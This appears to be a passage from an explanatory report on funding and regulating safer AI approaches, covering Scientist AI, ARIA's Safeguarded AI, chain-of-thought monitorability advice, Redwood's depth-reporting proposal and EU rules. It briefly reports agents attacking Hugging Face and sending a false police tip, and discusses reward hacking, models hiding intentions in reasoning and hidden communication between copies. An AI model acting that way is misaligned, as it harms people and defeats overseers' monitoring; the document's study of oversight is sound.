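| 100 | 12 points | 120 | 726 points |
| 500 | 52 points | 520 | 13,546 points |

When A's lead grows from 100 to 500 adopters, the total cost rises nearly 19-fold, because the funder has to pay more users and pay each of them more. A budget of 21 points would tip the whole market at the start. The same budget would win over only one user if A were 100 adopters ahead, and the next would choose A, while at 500 ahead it would be too small to win over anyone.

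A late subsidy therefore has to be large enough to complete the switch to B. A funder who pays for half the switch and then stops achieves very little, unless users' experience with B also led to lasting improvements in it.

### What it costs to move a scientist

In both models, people are free to change direction whenever they would gain from it. In practice, scientists have skills, equipment and interests that tie them to their subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change subjects.

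Most applicants to the NIH can propose almost any health research. The agency also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for a topic it wants studied more. Myers compared the text of each call with scientists' earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives two documents a high similarity score when they share rare topics. He then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on this similarity and on the money available.

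Competition complicates the estimate. A larger pot of money attracts more applicants, and scientists who expect a crowd may stay away, which makes them look less interested in money than they are. Myers dealt with this in two steps. He first predicted how likely every scientist was to apply and added up the predictions to get the expected number of rivals. Then he estimated each scientist's decision with the expected rivals included:

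chance of applying = constant + σ · similarity + φ · money + δ · expected rivals

The ratio of φ to σ measures how much similarity a scientist will give up for more money. *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides (Myers 2023), puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 1% more expected funding changes a scientist's direction by about 0.1%. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding.

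One standard deviation is a small move. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. All three are still virology.

The fourfold figure refers to the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a 20% chance of winning $500,000 can expect $100,000 on average. A funder could raise that to $400,000 by offering a 40% chance of $1 million. Calls for proposals on neglected topics can raise applicants' odds at little cost to the funder if few people apply.

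Similarity also matters far more than money in the raw data. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists responded to larger pots of money, but much less.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an early draft, which put the price of the fourfold increase at an extra $1 million a year. That implies ordinary funding of about $330,000 a year. At those prices, $10 million a year would support about 30 researchers who already work close to the funder's topic, or seven or eight who have to move one standard deviation. A small funder does better to support researchers who already work near its topic, or students who haven't yet specialised, than to pay established researchers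 to change course.

The money spent on scientists who move may still be well spent. Myers found that their change of direction lasted, and that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. More productive scientists seem to have pursued the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than make up for the extra cost. Myers warns that this holds for calls on the scale the NIH used at the time. A much larger programme would run out of scientists who were both productive and close to the topic.

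Across millions of papers and patents, Hill, Yin and colleagues found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. This is compatible with Myers's finding, because the people in that study chose to apply and mostly made small moves.

When funders change what they pay for, published science also changes less than the list of grants suggests. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions with the resulting publications in European and American health programmes. Funding policy clearly changed the projects but had a more moderate effect on the publications. AI safety funders should check what grantees produce, because researchers can describe existing work in a new way with almost no effort.

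Health research may be a poor guide to how much it costs to get AI researchers to change topics. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical lab equipment routinely cost more than $100,000. An AI researcher who switches from GRPO to evolution strategies can keep the same chips, models and test problems. Small changes are therefore probably cheaper in AI, though changes that need new chips or robots may not be. A funder of AI research also has to compete with companies that offer high salaries and far more computing power.

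### Paying for results instead of research

Grants pay for research before anyone knows whether it will work. Funders can instead promise to buy the result. In an advance market commitment, donors agree to top up the price of a product that doesn't yet have a profitable market, provided it meets a set standard and the seller keeps its price low.

The best-known case is the vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Companies signed ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. To encourage them to build enough factories, the scheme gave each company a share of the fund in proportion to the yearly supply it promised:

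share of the fund = promised doses per year / 200 million

GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses, which entitled each company to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. By 2018, the vaccine had reached nearly half of the target children in the eligible countries. More than 150 million children have received it, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

It is disputed how much of this the commitment achieved. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the scheme, accept that "we lack a valid counterfactual". A vaccine for rich countries already existed, and versions suited to poorer countries were in late trials. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2020) objected that most of the subsidy went to two companies whose vaccines were already close to market.

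Kremer and colleagues' best evidence that the scheme helped is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same organisation bought for poorer countries over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison covers only two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways, but it supports the claim that the money sped up delivery. It is much weaker evidence that the money caused anyone to invent a vaccine.

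The other dispute is about price. MSF calculated that the companies received $21 per child in total, including a base price of about $9. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be judged against the lowest one at which the companies would have taken part, which can be well above production costs. They estimate that offering $3.50 a dose was better than offering $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, though this estimate depends on how else the donors would have used the savings. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less.

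For AI, this kind of funding suits a safer approach that already works but is somewhat too expensive. OpenAI's smaller model that reasons for longer is one candidate, since its extra cost is known and its benefit has been measured. Weight-sparse networks are much further from a product. A promise to buy them would cost nothing unless somebody succeeded, but researchers would get no money in the meantime.

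Writing the standard is the harder problem. A clinical trial can show whether a vaccine prevents disease, but a monitorability score covers only particular tests, and a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would have a strong reason to train for them. For products far from the market, Kremer and colleagues recommend that the receiving countries pay part of the price, so that donors don't waste money on something that meets the specification but nobody wants. A similar rule for AI would show whether customers found a system useful, but not whether it was safe.

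### What a small budget can buy

The largest technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other capital projects. Foundations and governments spend far less on AI safety, though the total is harder to add up because people disagree about what counts. If safety funding were $1 billion a year and capital spending were $500 billion, safety funding would equal 0.2% of capital spending.

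At that ratio, funders can't pay for adoption. Compensating developers for a 10% increase in annual computing costs of $50 billion would take $5 billion a year for as long as the increase lasted. Research that halved the increase would save developers $2.5 billion a year, and the research would cost the same however much computing they used.

Funders also can't match the leading training runs. Kaplan's figure of 10^26 operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, gives a sense of the scale. An H100 chip at 40% of its top speed would need about 70 million hours to do that many. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the run would cost $140 million, not counting failed runs or experiments. A $10 million grant would cover 7% of that run, or 34 repeats of the $294,000 training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1.

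That comparison suggests three ways to get the most from a modest budget. Funders can test new ways of fine-tuning an existing open model, and most of the evidence about evolution strategies and reward hacking came from tests like these. They can pay for measurements, such as larger repeats of experiments that used one model and one task. They can also hire engineers to write faster software for a neglected approach. If that work cut the cost of a safer approach from ten times its rival's to five times, the delay would fall from about 15 months to 11, assuming that efficiency improves sixfold a year.

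Small experiments can't establish how an approach behaves at full scale, because they can miss a large alignment tax, as Davidson's example showed. Most outside funders would need a developer to run the experiment that separates the effects of architecture and better prediction on readable reasoning, or to lend them the computing power for it.

### Choosing what to speed up

In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a principle called differential technology development, under which funders and governments should try to bring forward risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Risk-reducing technologies include those that make a risky technology safer, defences against its effects, and substitutes that offer similar benefits with less danger. Using a sparse copy of a dense model to find deception would make an existing technology safer. An architecture that keeps long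 reasoning in text would be a substitute.

The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so a funder needs to know how a grant affects both the safer approach and its rival. Suppose the safer approach costs ten times as much as the rival, and a research project halves the safer approach's cost. If the rival can't use the discovery, the cost ratio falls to 5. If the discovery also makes the rival 20% cheaper, the ratio falls only to 10 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 6.25. With sixfold yearly progress, the safer approach is then about 12 months behind instead of 15, but the rival's developers also reach every new capability about six weeks sooner.

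Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable the extra three months are and on whether anyone uses the safer approach. If nobody does, the project has only sped up the riskier approach. Funders can reduce this danger by choosing work that is hard to transfer to the riskier approach, such as software for sparse weights, over general improvements in training.

A successful subsidy brings a version of the same problem. A temporary subsidy has a permanent effect only if the safer approach becomes good enough to win without it, and an approach that wins on cost makes powerful AI cheaper. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did this by making people prefer a small model's outputs to those of the much larger GPT-3. To improve safety overall, the gain in safety per unit of capability then has to outweigh the effect of getting more capability sooner.

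The funder must also judge which approach is safer before anyone has built it at scale. In Acemoglu's model, everyone knows which technology is dirty, because a coal plant's emissions don't depend on how good the plant is. But an AI system's safety traits can change as the system improves. The safety case for language agents, for example, weakened once developers trained them to pursue results.

By the time there is good evidence about which approaches stay safe, the leading one may be too far ahead for a small funder to affect. In the example based on Arthur's model, tipping one market after A had gained a lead of 100 cost as much as tipping 34 similar markets at the start. A funder who is still unsure can therefore justify small early grants to several approaches, even if most turn out badly. Larger grants should wait for tests on bigger models that measure the safety trait again at each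 step.

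## What funders and rule-makers have tried

In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit whose approach nobody has yet built at the scale of a commercial model. Britain's research agency ARIA has funded another alternative since 2024. Others have tried to use industry advice, public reporting and law to protect readable reasoning, a safety trait that leading systems already have.

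### LawZero and Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit AI safety lab LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It began with 15 staff and $30 million in funding, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). A Gates Foundation grant helped bring the total above US$35 million that August (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025).

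Government funding is on a different scale. Canada and Germany are backing Yoshua Bengio's LawZero with up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), or roughly US$210 million. At the chip prices DeepSeek assumed, that would pay for about one and a half training runs of 10^26 operations. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

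LawZero is using the money to build Scientist AI. Its main part is the Predictor, a model that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and what an action would lead to. The Predictor has no goals and doesn't choose actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes two unusual features of its training:

- Consequence-invariant training means that the Predictor's score doesn't depend on what its predictions cause in the world, so training can't teach it to steer events. Ordinary language models share this trait during pretraining, but lose it when developers add reinforcement learning.
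- Epistemic contextualisation means that the training data separates what people say from what is true. If a web page says that a product is safe, the Predictor learns that somebody made this claim, and has to work out why.

Suppose that half of all products of some kind are safe, and that sellers call 95% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones safe. By Bayes' rule, a seller's claim barely changes the estimate:

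P(safe | seller says so) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.51

If the same claim comes from a laboratory that approves 95% of safe products and only 10% of unsafe ones, the probability rises to about 0.90. The Predictor is supposed to treat people's goals as evidence too. For example, it should treat a villain's plan in a novel as evidence about the villain, without adopting the plan.

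LawZero wants to use the Predictor to check other AI systems. For example, if an agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the probability that the patch will do harm. If the limit were 1%, it would block a patch with an estimated risk of 3%.

In June 2026, Bengio's team published a formal argument that this would be safe, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The team argues that such patterns are rare among randomly initialised networks, and that training doesn't directly encourage them. Under these assumptions, the team proved that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that lets through more than a set amount of harm.

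The argument depends heavily on the assumption that coordinated errors are rare. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and the Predictor wrongly approves each with a probability of 10%. If the errors are independent, the whole plan has a one in ten billion chance of getting through. But errors can share a cause. If the training data lacks information about some biological hazard, the Predictor might underestimate the danger of all ten steps, even if it has no goal.

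### The objection that agents will win

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued that agents would beat purely predictive systems in the market, because a system that only predicts leaves people to do the work. The essay also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because they can choose what to try, what data to collect and what to compute. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to turn text predictors into agents, much as this argument suggests they would.

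*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. Scientist AI could then work alongside agents instead of replacing them, but customers would have to pay for the extra computation. If the Predictor used half as much computation as the agent, it would add 50% to the computing cost of each action it checked. A smaller Predictor would cost less but might not model the agent's work well enough to detect danger.

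Companies will pay this cost only if they lose something by going without a guardrail. Insurance could give them a reason to pay. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and an insurer could offer cover only to companies that use an approved guardrail. LawZero could also succeed without many sales if its work pushed other developers to make their models safer. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that LawZero would still celebrate that outcome.

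A customer could also turn the Predictor into an agent. A short program could use it to predict the results of 128 plans, then carry out the plan with the best predicted result. This model-based planner would tend to pick plans whose results the Predictor had overestimated. Bengio's team accepts that its guarantees cover goals arising inside the Predictor and don't prevent anyone from using it in an agent.

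By July 2026, LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year, but it hadn't decided what its product would be. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) still presented Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. Nobody has yet shown that the Predictor can judge the work of a leading agent at a price customers would pay.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. According to *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

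A guarantee of this kind has three parts: a mathematical model of the system, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate showing that the system meets the specification. Suppose an AI system controls the temperature of a tank, which is x degrees away from its target. Every minute, the controller halves the difference, so x becomes 0.5x. A possible certificate is the function V(x) = x², because it always falls:

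V(0.5x) = 0.25x² < x² = V(x), for every x except 0

This one inequality proves that the temperature approaches the target from any starting point, so nobody has to test them all. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, a suitable function is very hard to find but much easier to check, so a powerful AI system can do the search and people have to trust only a small checking program.

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning that this required. According to ARIA's funding page, up to five teams received money to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that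 many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive by default.

ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. It also stopped treating the gatekeeper as its main route to impact, because timely international agreement had become less likely. Ammann, the new director, wants to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. An American military research programme had already shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks, including on a manned helicopter, but proofs for large systems took too much work to write.

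These changes also altered how the programme might influence the choice between approaches to AI. A gatekeeper requirement would have favoured AI systems that could supply guarantees. The new tools check an AI system's output, such as a program or a chip design, whatever approach the system uses. ARIA is therefore trying to make verification cheap enough that people adopt it without being required to.

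The tools could still affect how developers train their models. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use proof checking as a training signal. A model can pass software tests by exploiting a gap in them, but a valid proof has to cover every case. This makes reward hacking harder, though a model can still exploit a badly written specification. Ammann expects people to focus their checking on specifications and assumptions. Training on proof checking would also make models more capable, so the programme may speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safer.

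The programme runs until the end of 2027. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. Ammann's document sets out the demonstrations the programme aims to produce, and says its most important applications would probably come from other people after the programme ends.

The British and Canadian governments also support a broader programme, which offers grants of up to C$1.8 million for research on keeping advanced AI transparent, predictable and responsive to human oversight (Government of Canada, 2025). Researchers can also apply for computing power that universities rarely have, and private investors may fund commercial products. The programme isn't tied to an alternative approach, so its most direct effect may be to lower the alignment tax on the approaches developers already use.

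### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that OpenAI founded in 2023 with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In January 2026, eight months before the Astra dispute, it published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which turned much of Korbak and colleagues' argument into advice for developers. The Forum recommended that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long series of steps, until people can learn as much by reading a network's internals.

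The condition "all else equal" greatly weakens the advice. Developers consider recurrent depth because it offers more capability for the money, so that condition isn't met. If two designs cost the same and performed equally well, a developer would lose nothing by choosing the more readable one.

The Forum also suggested that developers might reject a change that slightly increased capability but made the reasoning much harder to read, which would mean accepting a small alignment tax. But it didn't define "slightly" or "much", and said that other considerations could override its recommendations. It also warned that commercial pressure could put an end to readable reasoning.

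OpenAI's reported use of recurrent depth in Astra is therefore hard to call a breach. OpenAI could say that Astra still needs written reasoning for long tasks, and the Forum set no limit that would contradict this. The advice may have been one reason OpenAI limited the technique, but the company also relied on readable reasoning for its own monitoring.

### Redwood Research's proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) describes what companies could publish to let outsiders check claims like Pachocki's about Astra's depth.

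Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their leading models, and an independent organisation would verify the figures. It could interview employees instead of seeing the designs, and employees would also have a way to report false statements. Companies could express depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated by the same method, so that differences in counting methods wouldn't distort the comparison.

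The reports would include every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, even if the company used it only internally. Redwood argues for including prototypes because a company can abandon a design more cheaply early in its development. Arthur's model leads to the same conclusion, because a design becomes harder to displace as more people build on it.

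Companies could also compare what models can do with and without written reasoning. Suppose that, in past models, ability without written reasoning rose by one point for every two points of overall ability. If a new design raises both by two points, its ability without written reasoning has risen twice as much as the trend would predict. A test like this could help separate the effect of an architecture from general progress, which has been the main difficulty in interpreting Astra's results.

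Redwood also wants companies to publish their evidence about monitorability and let outside experts run their own tests, perhaps every six months. Finally, it wants each company to publish a policy on architectures that allow much more hidden reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies these architectures, what evidence would show that one is still monitorable, and how much performance the company would give up to keep its models readable.

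The proposal also covers communication between AI systems. Suppose ten copies of a model, each with a depth of 4,000, work one after another. The total depth stays at 4,000 if they exchange readable messages, because the count restarts at each message, but rises to 40,000 if they pass on hidden states. Some ways of sharing internal memory could allow a lot of hidden communication while adding little depth, so Redwood also wants companies to describe how their systems communicate.

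This would give the public much better evidence than Pachocki's single sentence did. But the proposal is voluntary, and a company that joined alone would have to reveal some of its intellectual property and publish unflattering results, while its rivals could keep both private.

### Duties under European law

European law already requires some of this information. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can comply by following a code of practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

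The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers by the time they put it on the market. The report must describe the model's architecture at a high level and explain how it differs from that of the company's other models. It must also cover anything that materially changes the risks in ways that matter for managing them. The code's examples include new architectures that make AI much more efficient or capable, and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read.

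Those examples closely match the reports about Astra. A signatory that released a looped model with less readable reasoning would have to tell the AI Office if the change materially affected the risks. The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the office accepts that it is acting in good faith, but it must still send an interim report with this information on time. During the Astra dispute, Constantin noted that the code turns the request in Korbak and colleagues' paper into a filing with the AI Office.

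The code differs from Redwood's proposal in who learns about a change and when. Companies send these reports to the AI Office, so outside researchers may never see the details. Companies must report when a model goes on the market, which could be long after they began using it internally. They must also describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months, but only at a high level.

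The code could discourage designs that are hard to monitor, though it doesn't prohibit them. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for the limits of their safeguards. If monitoring became less effective, a company that relies on reading the chain of thought would have to allow for that. However, each company proposes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopt the code.

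Another argument for legal duties concerns responsibility after something goes wrong. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare, argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that scrutability must not be sacrificed for capability. It opens with incidents from that summer, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department. Without a readable chain of thought, a developer may not be able to tell whether a system misunderstood its instructions or deliberately ignored them.

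### Why rules and grants work differently

A company that pays for safety when its rivals don't can lose customers to them. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100, and the safer approach costs an extra 5. If both use the same approach, each gets 50. If only one uses the cheaper approach, it gets 70 and its rival gets 30.

| | B uses the cheaper approach | B uses the safer approach |
|---|---|---|
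| **A uses the cheaper approach** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 70, B earns 25 |
| **A uses the safer approach** | A earns 25, B earns 70 | A earns 45, B earns 45 |

Each developer earns 25 more with the cheaper approach, whatever the other does, so a grant that covered only the extra cost of 5 would not change their choice. A funder would have to pay each of them more than 25. A rule requiring both to use the safer approach would cost each of them only 5.

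This advantage depends on the rule covering every significant competitor. If B were outside the rule, A would earn 25 and B would earn 70. The EU partly avoids this problem by applying its law to every company that sells in its market, wherever it is based.

A rule also has to be based on something an inspector can measure. Opaque serial depth is a candidate because engineers can calculate it from a model's design. But a simple limit on depth could ban the wrong systems. A limit of twice Gemma 4's depth would have ruled out DiffusionGemma, which was about as easy to monitor, but would have allowed an ordinary model that had learned to hide its intentions in its written reasoning. Redwood's proposal would let a company show that a deep design can still be monitored, which makes a rule fairer but harder to enforce.

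Other safety traits are even less ready for regulation. Inspectors have no agreed way to measure how strongly a model resists reward hacking, and a company could train its model to pass whichever test they chose.

A government can fund research on Scientist AI without persuading any company to use it, and can stop paying if the research fails. A failed grant wastes money but doesn't force a whole industry to use a worse approach, as a mistaken rule can. However, a grant doesn't remove the cheaper approach from the market or raise its price. It changes what developers choose only if the safer approach becomes at least as profitable, or if the research produces something regulators can measure.

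### Computation as a handle for regulation

Training a leading model takes so much computation that only a few developers can afford it, which makes rules easier to apply. Sastry and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this gives governments a way to regulate AI. Large collections of chips are easy to detect, officials can count chips and restrict access to them, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Governments can't track ideas or data in the same way.

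Lawmakers use training computation to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10^26.

More efficient training weakens these thresholds. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. The cost of the training run will fall from $140 million to $14 million, and after another 15 months to $1.4 million. More developers can then reach the capability, and their models may fall below the threshold. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below California's threshold.

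Regulators could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to supervise many more companies and many harmless models. They could also choose which models to cover by capability, which requires testing each one. The most capable systems will probably still come from companies with a lot of computing power, so a rule for those companies could keep working after less capable systems have spread beyond its reach.

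A change of approach could weaken regulators' ability to oversee AI through large data centres faster than steady progress does. Gradient descent works best when thousands of chips sit close together and exchange large amounts of data. Evolution strategies need little communication between chips, so a developer could more easily spread training over many small sites, though for now this is practical only for fine-tuning. The code of practice lists better techniques for distributed training among the changes that companies should report to the AI Office, so regulators would have some warning if training stopped depending on large data centres.
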